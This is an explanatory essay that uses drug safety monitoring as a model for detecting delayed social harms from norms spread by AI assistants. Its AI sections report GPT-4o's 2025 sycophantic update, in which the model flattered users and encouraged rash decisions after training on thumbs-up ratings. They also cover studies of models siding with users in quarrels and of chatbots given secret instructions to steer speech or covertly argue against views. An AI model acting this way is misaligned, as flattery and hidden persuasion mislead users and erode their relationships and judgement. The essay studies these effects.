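# Drug safety monitoring as a model for detecting delayed harms of norms adopted through AI

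## Drug safety monitoring and the norms people take from AI systems

Pharmacovigilance, or drug safety monitoring, is the search for harms from medicines, mostly after regulators have approved them. Some harms appear only after years of use, or only in kinds of patients who were not in the trials, so a regulator that stopped looking once a drug was approved would miss them. Values, rules of conduct and policies that people adopt through AI systems may pose a similar problem. It matters how people would discover that one of these was a mistake, and how soon, because the case for letting values change gradually depends on people noticing their mistakes in time.

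A norm is a value, rule of conduct or policy that people or institutions follow and expect others to follow. An AI norm is one that spreads because AI systems apply it by default, recommend it or write it into decisions. A delayed harm is one that appears, or can first be recognised, long after people adopt the drug or norm that causes it. Drug regulators have dealt with delayed harms for about sixty years, since the discovery in 1961 that the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects.

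### How the monitoring works

The World Health Organization (WHO) overview *Regulation and Prequalification* defines pharmacovigilance as detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing adverse effects and any other problem with a medicine or vaccine. A company first tests a drug in clinical trials, on a relatively small number of selected people and for a short time. A regulator approves the drug if its benefits seem to justify the known risks. Once it is on sale, patients, clinicians and manufacturers report health problems in people taking it, and the regulator's staff search the reports for signs of harms not previously linked to the drug. Researchers then study the suspected link, often in the health records of large populations. If the evidence supports the link, the regulator acts, for example by adding a warning, requiring an extra check on patients or withdrawing the drug. According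 to Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), reports received in the year to November 2025 informed advice on the risk of pancreatitis with weight-loss medicines, led to tighter liver checks for some menopause treatments and triggered the recall of a mislabelled batch of paracetamol.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026, gives the current official definitions of several terms in this field. An adverse event is anything medically bad that happens to someone exposed to a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. An adverse reaction is a harmful and unintended response for which a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. A man who breaks his wrist a week after starting a blood-pressure tablet has had an adverse event. If he fell because the tablet made him dizzy, he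 has also had an adverse reaction.

EMA relaxes this distinction for reporting purposes. It treats any event that someone reports spontaneously, meaning without a prompt from a study or a company programme, as a suspected reaction, even if the reporter gave no opinion about the cause. Beyond that, a report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter and a suspected medicine. These light requirements let the system collect early suspicions, along with many coincidences.

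A signal is information suggesting a new causal link between an exposure and a harm, strong enough to deserve investigation. Few suspicions get that far. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency received nearly 1.8 million reports of suspected reactions to authorised medicines during 2025, and its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals. National regulators had validated 27 of those and EMA's staff the other 33, which suggests that the great majority of the 1,201 went no further.

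Exposure is contact with the drug or norm. Dividing the number of reported harms by the number of people exposed gives a reporting rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that two drugs each draw 200 reports of liver damage, but one has 10,000 users and the other has 10 million. The first drug's reporting rate is a thousand times higher. Even a rate is hard to interpret alone, because liver damage also occurs in people who take neither drug. Investigators therefore want a comparison group of similar people without the exposure, whose outcomes show what would have happened anyway.

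Latency is the time between exposure and the appearance of the harm. People suspect a drug without statistical analysis when a rash appears the day after the first tablet. If the harm appears ten years later, the patient may have stopped taking the drug, will probably have taken many others, and has no particular reason to suspect it.

### The report databases

Five collections of reports come up often in discussions of drug safety. The United States has had two, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), mainly for drugs, and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The European Union has EudraVigilance, Britain has the Yellow Card scheme, and the WHO's programme for drug monitoring pools reports from its member countries in VigiBase. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) compares how large several of them were at the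 end of 2025.

| Database | Who runs it | Reports held | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO programme | 42.4 million | Panajotovikj and Mestres, December 2025 |
| EudraVigilance | European Medicines Agency | 31.2 million, on 17.9 million cases | EMA, March 2026 |
| FAERS | US Food and Drug Administration | 26.3 million | Panajotovikj and Mestres, December 2025 |
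| VAERS | Food and Drug Administration, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2.7 million | Panajotovikj and Mestres, December 2025 |
| Yellow Card | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.3 million | MHRA, November 2025 |

Adding these figures together would count some reports twice, because Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports that appear in both VigiBase and FAERS. Counts of a single database can also differ. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, took a count of 32.8 million FAERS reports from a public dashboard on 11 March 2026, about 6.5 million more than the December figure. New reports cannot explain the gap, because FAERS receives a little over two million a year. Lakhan counted reports rather than cases and removed no further duplicates, which may account for much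 of the difference.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had launched the dashboard, called the Adverse Event Monitoring System, that day. It replaces FAERS and also displays the VAERS data. The agency had previously handled about six million reports a year, on everything from vaccines to animal feed, in seven separate databases.

Having more reports does not remove the basic weakness of such data. The FDA warns users of the new system that a report does not establish that the product caused the event, and that the reports cannot be used to calculate how often an event occurs. The arthritis drug Humira has the most reports in Lakhan's ranking, with 662,612. That number reflects how many people take it, how long it has been on the market and how diligently people report on it. FAERS has no reliable count of the people exposed, so its data alone cannot separate these influences from actual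 danger.

Regulators have begun to accept some reports about AI. The Yellow Card scheme takes them for medical devices that contain AI, though according to MHRA (2026) reporting rates for these devices are currently low. The agency has made detecting AI-related adverse events the topic of its annual student essay competition. None of the five systems covers an assistant's advice about a family quarrel, because that advice is not a medical product.

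### How an AI norm reaches people

People get drugs by prescription or over the counter, while a norm from an AI system can reach them in at least three ways. Each way leaves different evidence of who encountered the norm and when.

Developers set some norms as default behaviour. Large AI companies publish rules for how their models should act, such as when to recommend professional help or whether to volunteer an opinion on a disputed question, and train the models to follow them. Most users have probably never read these rules, but a change to one paragraph can alter a very large number of conversations once the next model is released. Norms set this way are convenient to monitor because the rules are public and dated.

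Advice leaves much less evidence behind than a drug does. Someone asks an assistant whether to lend money to a brother, follows the answer, and perhaps repeats the reasoning to a friend a month later. Nobody has written the norm down, and no two users get quite the same words. The norm spreads as a tendency across many conversations, so a person who sees only their own is unlikely to notice it.

Institutions can also adopt a norm and impose it. If a school drafts its discipline policy with an AI assistant, or an employer has a model sort complaints before anyone reads them, a leaning in the model's output can become a rule for everyone under that institution. Many of those people may never have used an AI product and may not know that one influenced the decision, so they could hardly report its role. But a policy's effects are easier to study because it has a written text, a start date and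 a defined scope, and a neighbouring school without the policy makes a reasonable comparison group.

### A measured case: ChatGPT's words in spoken English

Researchers have measured one modest habit passing from AI to people. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people have begun to say words that ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". The researchers studied speech because a writer can paste in a model's words without adopting them. The revised version, with data to April 2026, covers 824,634 episodes of English-language podcasts, about 737,000 hours, all of which passed a screen for unscripted conversation.

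The researchers had no group of English speakers unaffected by ChatGPT to compare against, so they used a method called synthetic control. For each word they studied, they found a weighted mix of other words whose monthly use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, choosing only from words for which ChatGPT shows no marked preference. The mix estimates how often the word would have been used after the release without ChatGPT, and the difference between that and its actual use is the estimated effect.

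In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about a third in business and education podcasts, though the education result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rise was weak in a general sample, and use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The effect vanished when the researchers repeated the analysis with various earlier dates in place of the real release date, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT merely picked up an existing trend.

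Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later dropped below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in the general sample. By then the word had become notorious as a mark of machine writing and newer models were using it less, and Yakura and colleagues think both contributed to the drop. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

The researchers added an experiment with 496 people because the podcasts cannot show that talking to a chatbot changes a particular person's speech. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only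 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar drift at machine-learning conferences, based on more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations. This is weaker evidence of adoption because academic speakers often work from prepared text.

Preferring the word "meticulous" is very different from holding a moral view, and Yakura and colleagues leave open whether more consequential associations and patterns of thought spread in the same way. The podcast sample consists of people who choose to speak in public, and the experiment lasted a single session. Still, only 3% noticed the influence, which is a concern for anyone planning to rely on user reports, because people don't report influences they are unaware of. The change was also unusually easy to study because most users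 spent about 18 months talking to one model with peculiar habits, its exact release date was known, and podcasters had left years of earlier recordings. There is probably no comparable record of how people treat their relatives.

### An example: assistants that take the user's side

A more consequential candidate is an assistant's habit of taking the user's side in personal conflicts. Suppose a woman writes that her sister has forgotten her birthday again, and asks whether she is right to stop calling. The assistant, which has only her account, replies that her hurt is valid and that she is entitled to some distance. One such answer may be kind, and even correct. But across millions of quarrels, these answers could teach a norm that whoever is telling the story is in the right and need not make the first move. The suspected delayed harm is that fewer people repair their relationships.

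This norm could spread by every route. Training may make it the assistant's default, users may receive it as advice, and an employer that uses the same assistant to draft guidance on staff disputes could make it policy.

In drug safety terms, the exposure is a conversation in which the assistant sides with the user, and the developer is best placed to count such conversations. The adverse event is a rift that nobody mends. Families fell out long before chatbots existed, so a single rift is very weak evidence that an assistant caused harm. A comparison group would need people with similar quarrels who got more balanced answers or didn't ask an assistant at all. Latency is especially hard to measure. Researchers have tested experimentally how side-taking answers affect people's intentions immediately afterwards, but an estrangement has no clear date of onset. Relatives don't call each other,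 and they may need years to see that the silence is permanent.

Some users are describing a partner or parent who mistreats them, and an assistant that supports their decision to leave may be doing them good. A monitoring system that counted every break as damage would record any such benefit as a harm. The sister shares the loss if the relationship ends, but she never used the assistant and would not know there was anything to report.

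## Testing in stages before and during release

Before a drug goes on sale, its manufacturer tests it on groups of increasing size, so that few people have taken it if it turns out to be dangerous. There are three numbered phases of testing before approval and a fourth after it. RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a handbook for people who work in drug regulation, gives the usual purpose, size and length of each phase. The last column of the table, calculated as explained below, shows the highest risk of a given harm that remains plausible if nobody in the phase suffers it.

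| Phase | Main purpose | People | Length | Risk still plausible after no cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months to 1 year | 3% to 14% |
| 2 | Whether the drug works, and its safety | 100 to 300 | Several months to 2 years | 1% to 3% |
| 3 | Benefit and safety in the intended patients | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 0.1% to 1% |
| 4 | Benefit and safety after approval | Several thousand | Varies | 0.06%, with 5,000 people |

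Phase 1 mostly detects common harms that appear quickly, such as vomiting or a sharp fall in blood pressure at a particular dose. In Phase 2, researchers give the drug to patients with the disease and get a first idea of whether it works and what its more common side effects are. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. According to the FDA, Phase 3 supplies most of the safety data and is more likely than the earlier phases to show rare or long-term side effects. Only about 25% to 30% of drugs get past Phase 3. Phase 4 studies follow patients once the drug is on the market.

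### What a trial without any cases rules out

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it. One person escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n people in a trial escape with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the true risk could still be 1 in 1,000. At that risk, there could be 2,000 cases among two million later users. Only people who took the drug count towards n, so if half of the 3,000 were on a placebo, the bound doubles to 1 in 500.

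The rule applies to harms so unusual that a single case would attract attention. Trials are worse at detecting increases in harms that are already common. If 30 out of 3,000 people would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug causes three more, the total of 33 gives little reason to suspect the drug, because chance alone often moves such a count by five or six.

Short follow-up is a separate problem, and adding patients does not solve it. The p in the formula is the risk during the trial. If q is a patient's eventual risk and F is the share of eventual cases that appear before the trial ends, then p = qF. A trial with no cases shows only that p is below about 3/n, so q could be as high as about 3/(nF). If, for example, 1% of cases appear in the first year, a one-year trial of 3,000 people with no cases would still allow an eventual risk of 10%. If no cases appear before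 the second year, F is zero, and the trial puts no limit on the eventual risk, even with three million people.

Regulators know this and accept considerable uncertainty. International guidance published by the FDA on drugs for long-term use says 300 to 600 patients are usually enough to observe delayed reactions that affect between 0.5% and 5% of people. It acknowledges that some serious reactions may begin only after six months of treatment, and asks for about 100 patients to be treated for a year. By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has a particular reaction, the risk could still be 3%. Some of these drugs are also for conditions that last for decades, much longer than the year of testing.

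### Surrogate endpoints and what emerges later

Companies can shorten a trial by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Researchers can learn within months whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours, but may need years to learn whether it lengthens life. The FDA's accelerated approval programme allows drugs for serious conditions onto the market on this kind of evidence and requires later studies to confirm the benefit, because a drug may shrink tumours without helping anyone live longer. A shorter trial also gives delayed side effects less time to appear.

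In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed all 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 (69%), at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were new warnings on the label. Six drugs received a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and two left the market for safety reasons.

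Figures for drugs in general are lower, partly because researchers have counted only the more serious actions. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) examined the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one later safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an official safety communication. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years. Drugs with accelerated approval had events at about twice the rate of other drugs. The FDA has cautioned that such comparisons cannot prove that faster approval causes the excess, since drugs that qualify for it differ from others in many ways.

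Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, studied a newer cohort that overlaps with Downing's. Of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 (23%) had later safety actions. The study focused mainly on a 2007 law that gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time from approval to that action fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years afterwards. The share of drugs with an action within five years also fell, from 21% to 14%, though chance could explain that difference.

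The 23% and 32% figures are hard to judge, because a low figure could mean either that trials had caught most of the dangers or that nobody had found the remaining ones. Still, roughly a quarter of new drugs later turned out to have a risk serious enough for the FDA to act on, even after years of trials and a government review, and AI companies test their products for much less time.

### How AI companies test a release

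AI developers also release products in stages. In an A/B test, a company gives a random sample of users the new version, leaves the others on the old one, and compares the two groups. In a staged rollout, it then gradually raises the share of users on the new version and can stop if something goes wrong. Random assignment provides a comparison group as good as a Phase 3 trial's, and often much larger. But a company that finishes its rollout in a few days has no comparison group after that. Companies also tend to measure outcomes their software already records, such as ratings and how often people come back.

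The best documented failure of this process is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published a short statement about the failure and then, on 2 May, a longer review.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably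 made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The update went through four kinds of review:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which had the power to block a launch, concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.
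- In hands-on testing, some of the company's experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI's numbers were favourable, but its testers were uneasy. It launched because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

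The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was complete about five days after the rollout began. In that time the model had flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

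No drug regulator could reverse a mistake that fast. But the behaviour was obvious from a single answer, and a milder change in the same direction would probably have lasted past the weekend. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed something odd had no announcement to connect it with. Neither of the company's accounts describes any attempt to find out what happened to people who had acted on the model's advice.

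The thumbs-up had served as a surrogate endpoint. It was quick to collect and often informative, and it stood in for whether the answer helped the user, which takes longer to measure. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some versions early, and block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good.

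### Experiments on assistants that take the user's side

The rollback removed an extreme form of sycophancy, which is widespread among AI models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on 11,587 questions and statements, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged that the poster behaved badly, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

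The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to take the user's side about as often as commercial models do, and another to disagree.

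All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. After the live chats, people with the side-taking chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than the others did, and half a point (10%) less willing to make repairs. The differences were one and a half to three times as large with imagined quarrels. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who got the disapproving response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the endorsement.

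Telling participants whether a reply came from a person or an AI did not significantly change how the reply affected their judgement, so a label saying "written by AI" is unlikely to protect people from that effect.

The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. They therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from the flattering answers and how much from the critical ones. They also recorded only immediate intentions and written messages, so it is unknown whether participants later called their brothers or flatmates.

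Participants preferred the side-taking answers, which seems the most worrying result for a developer's own testing. They rated these answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. In an A/B test that measured ratings and return visits, the version that made people less willing to apologise would score higher.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A single-session experiment may exaggerate how much AI affects people in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a much longer trial, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly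 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. This fits with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which found across 18,978 conversations that AI systems beat championship debaters at changing minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. AI can be extremely persuasive when someone discusses the subject with it, but people using a chatbot for their own purposes seldom have that kind of conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

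This is the best evidence so far against the worry that AI systems quietly shift what people believe, and it should lower estimates of how fast a norm spreads through passing remarks. It applies less to the side-taking example, because someone who asks an assistant about a sister has raised the subject and wants an answer, which is closer to the open conversation. Participants in the covert group also already held a view on the policy, whereas a person may have no settled view on who should call first after a quarrel.

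A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is also very hard to detect. By the standard formula, a simple two-group comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, although good information on people's earlier views reduces that number. Even if the effect is real, eight weeks of data can't show whether it would fade when the conversations stopped or keep accumulating. It would hardly matter if it faded, but could matter a great deal if it accumulated for ten years.

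### Effects that need years, or most of the population

The formula for latency applies unchanged to norms. If few estrangements become recognisable within eight weeks, F is tiny, and enrolling another million users hardly improves the trial. The same is true of effects on loneliness, discussed in a later section. Running the trial for five years would help, but the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year of its launch.

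Trials on a small share of users, however long they run, also miss effects that depend on how many other people follow the norm. Medicine has a few such cases. Heavy use of an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria, which harm patients who never took it, and a trial with a few hundred people would never reveal that. The problem is probably much more common with norms, because a norm governs how people treat one another.

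Consider two sisters who have fallen out, and suppose the rift lasts only if neither of them calls. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Each sister, left to herself, has a 40% chance of not calling, and an assistant that takes her side raises this to 60%. If the sisters decide independently, the chance of a lasting rift is:

- 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% if neither has the side-taking assistant
- 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% if one has it
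- 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% if both have it

A company that tries the assistant on 1% of its users will almost always test only one of the sisters. It will measure a rise of 8 percentage points, but the rise will be 20 points once everyone has the assistant.

A bigger trial does not fix this. If the company gives the assistant to a random half of the population, people with it have an average risk of 30% and people without it 20%, because half of each group have a sister who uses it. The measured difference is 10 points, still half the true effect. To measure the whole effect, the company would have to switch entire families or towns to the new version and compare them with others on the old one.

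Even that calculation assumes that each sister's chance of calling doesn't depend on what anyone else does. In practice, a mother or an old friend might press one of them to call. If the mother has adopted the same norm from her own assistant, that pressure disappears, and not calling starts to look normal.

### Whether AI should need approval like a drug

Some people have proposed that governments license the most advanced AI models as the FDA licenses drugs. The GPT-4o episode gives the proposal some support. After a small A/B test, the company alone decided whether to release the new version to 500 million people, and it trusted its users' ratings over its testers' doubts. A regulator with no stake in those ratings might have decided differently. Cheng and colleagues argue that the market is unlikely to correct sycophancy because users like it, and suggest that regulators could require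 audits of a model's behaviour before release. Approval in stages would also keep some people on the old version for longer, which preserves a comparison group that nobody can recreate once everyone has switched.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how well the drug model fits. By approval regulation they mean a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence partly on the results. They find several poor fits if governments apply it simplistically to advanced AI:

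- It is hard to say what the product is. A tablet has a fixed composition, while developers keep changing a model and its instructions after release.
- Nobody knows all the harms to test for, or can put sensible probabilities on them.
- Harm may spread from users to other people.
- Several companies may share responsibility, for example when one trains a model and another builds a service on it.

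Carpenter and Ezell expect that better testing methods and experience with lighter forms of AI regulation will overcome some of these difficulties.

Another objection to licensing is that the agency would have to decide which effects of advice are harms. Drug regulators rarely have to defend their list of harms, because almost everyone agrees that liver failure is bad. But people disagree, for moral and religious reasons, about when a break between relatives is a harm, and an agency that licensed an assistant's advice about families would have to decide. Giving a government that power over advice that hundreds of millions of people receive seems riskier than giving it power over tablets. Requiring tests and publishing the results would avoid much of this risk, because the agency would not have to judge the advice itself.

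Testing before release would also delay useful models. Phase 3 alone takes one to four years, and a trial that long would still miss most harms that take a decade to appear. Pre-release testing does rather little to prevent such delayed harms, though it could plausibly have stopped the April 2025 update if the tests had covered sycophancy.

Accelerated approval may be a more useful precedent than full approval because it allows early release on short-term evidence but obliges the company to keep studying the product. This obligation seems to affect what people find. Mooghali and colleagues report that the FDA later took safety action on 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for those analyses where it already suspected trouble, which would explain some of the gap. A regulator could similarly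 let a developer release a new default in an AI system on the condition that it measure a named outcome, such as contact between relatives, one and three years later.

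## Reports from people who suspect they were harmed

Once a drug or an AI model is in general use, nobody is following most of the people exposed to it. Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which are cheap to collect and can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. But somebody first has to connect the harm with its cause, which is very hard when the harm is an estrangement and the cause is a norm adopted through AI.

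### From a harm to a coded report

Take the man who broke his wrist a week after starting a blood-pressure tablet. Five things have to happen before a regulator's staff can count his fall as a suspected reaction:

1. The harm occurs. The tablet lowers his blood pressure too far, and he gets dizzy on the stairs and falls.
2. Someone notices it. He can hardly miss a broken wrist, but he may forget the dizzy spell.
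3. Someone attributes it to the product. He, his wife or his doctor has to suspect the tablet and not the loose stair carpet.
4. Someone reports it, which means finding the form and spending the time to fill it in.
5. Someone codes it. If he writes that he "came over funny on the stairs", staff translate this into standard terms such as "dizziness", "fall" and "wrist fracture". The terms come from MedDRA, an international dictionary for medical regulators, and they let a computer group his case with similar ones.

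A report is valid once it identifies the patient, the reporter, the medicine and the suspected reaction. Dates, doses and a list of other medicines make it far more useful, but it is valid without them.

The duty to report falls mainly on companies and professionals. In Germany, for example, professional codes oblige doctors and pharmacists to report adverse reactions, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers must forward the reports they receive, within 15 days if the reaction is serious. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital, disables them permanently, causes a birth defect or is otherwise medically important. Reporting is voluntary for patients and their relatives, but EU legislation that took effect in 2012 requires member states to encourage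 it.

### How many harms go unreported

Most adverse reactions are never reported to the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for adverse reactions in a group of patients, so they could work out how many were missing from the official reporting system. The median share missing was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

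Under-reporting was only somewhat lower for serious reactions. In general practice, the median was 80% for the more serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, it was 95% even for the more serious ones. Across nineteen studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

These figures are probably too optimistic for delayed harms, because the researchers could count only reactions they recognised. If a drug causes a cancer fifteen years later and nobody suspects the link, the case is missing from both the intensive search and the official system.

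The estimates of under-reporting are also old, and Dubrall and colleagues argue that most are out of date because the rules have changed and the number of reports has grown. Their own data suggest that less has changed for serious reactions. From 2012 to 2020, Germany received a steady 2.9 to 3.4 reports of serious reactions a year for every 10,000 patients with a prescription. Unless drugs became safer over those years, the share of serious reactions that went unreported probably stayed about the same.

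Two reviews from 2023 examine why people stay silent. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, collected 65 studies of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. They sorted the reasons using a list of "deadly sins" that a researcher named Inman proposed in 1976:

- Ignorance came up in 86% of the studies. It includes failing to recognise a reaction, not knowing where to report it, and believing that only serious reactions count.
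- Lethargy, in 85%, covers lack of time, lack of interest and forgetting.
- Complacency, in 46%, is the belief that only well-tolerated drugs get onto the market.
- Diffidence, in 45%, is the fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion.
- Insecurity, in 34%, is the belief that nobody can really tell whether a particular drug caused a particular reaction.

These are percentages of studies, not of clinicians. In studies that mentioned insecurity, an average of about a third of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. These respondents were holding themselves to a standard of proof that the system doesn't require. Training sessions increase reporting, but the improvement fades. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their previous review in 2009.

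There is much less research on patients. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies. Ignorance was again the most common reason for not reporting, in 10 of them, followed by complacency and lethargy, in 6 each. Some patients thought that reporting was the doctor's job, or had told a doctor who played the problem down. Others didn't bother because the reaction had passed. In all three studies that found an effect of education, better educated people were more likely to report, so harms to less educated patients are probably harder to find in the databases.

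### Why more reports need not mean more harm

Reporting can also rise without any increase in harm. The number of reports a regulator should expect is roughly

reports = people exposed × risk per person × share of harms reported

Suppose 100,000 people take a drug, 1% of them have a reaction and 6% of the reactions get reported, so the regulator receives 60 reports. If it receives 120 the next year, it can't tell why from the count alone. The drug may have become twice as dangerous, perhaps because of a manufacturing fault. It may also have twice as many users, or a television programme may have prompted twice as many of the affected people to report.

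In Germany, a jump in reports of suspected side effects came from a change in reporting rules rather than an increase in harm. From November 2017, companies had to send the European database all the non-serious reports they received. Dubrall and colleagues found that the rate rose from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients with an outpatient prescription in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Counting reports per patient removes the effect of growing drug use. Most of the extra reports were non-serious and came from consumers.

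Earlier research that Dubrall and colleagues cite found that health professionals are also more inclined to report reactions to recently authorised drugs and reactions that are serious or unexpected. Attention to one product can draw reports away from others. German doctors' reports on ordinary drugs fell in 2021, and one suggested explanation is that doctors gave priority to reactions to the new COVID-19 vaccines.

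The preference for new products is particularly unhelpful for detecting delayed harms. Clinicians are most alert in a drug's first years on the market, before a harm that takes ten years to develop can appear. By the time it does, the drug is familiar and people have largely stopped suspecting it.

### The same chain for a social harm

Suppose that an assistant's habit of taking the user's side causes 10,000 lasting rifts between relatives. Nobody has measured how many of the people affected would report them, so the chances of reporting in this table are illustrative assumptions.

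| Stage | Assumed chance of getting this far from the previous stage | Rifts left |
|---|---|---|
| The rift occurs | | 10,000 |
| Someone notices it as a harm | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Someone attributes it to the assistant | 0.02 | 100 |
| Someone reports it | 0.05 | 5 |

If 6% of 10,000 drug reactions were reported, there would be 600 reports. The 10,000 rifts produce 5, which would have to stand out among complaints from hundreds of millions of users.

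Attribution loses the largest share of potential reports. If everyone who noticed the harm traced it to the assistant, there would be 250 reports instead of 5, even if only 1 in 20 of them reported it. If everyone who suspected the assistant reported it, there would be 100, and if everyone noticed the rift as a harm, there would be 10. A reporting button or an advertising campaign mostly gets more people to report what they already suspect, which is easier than improving attribution.

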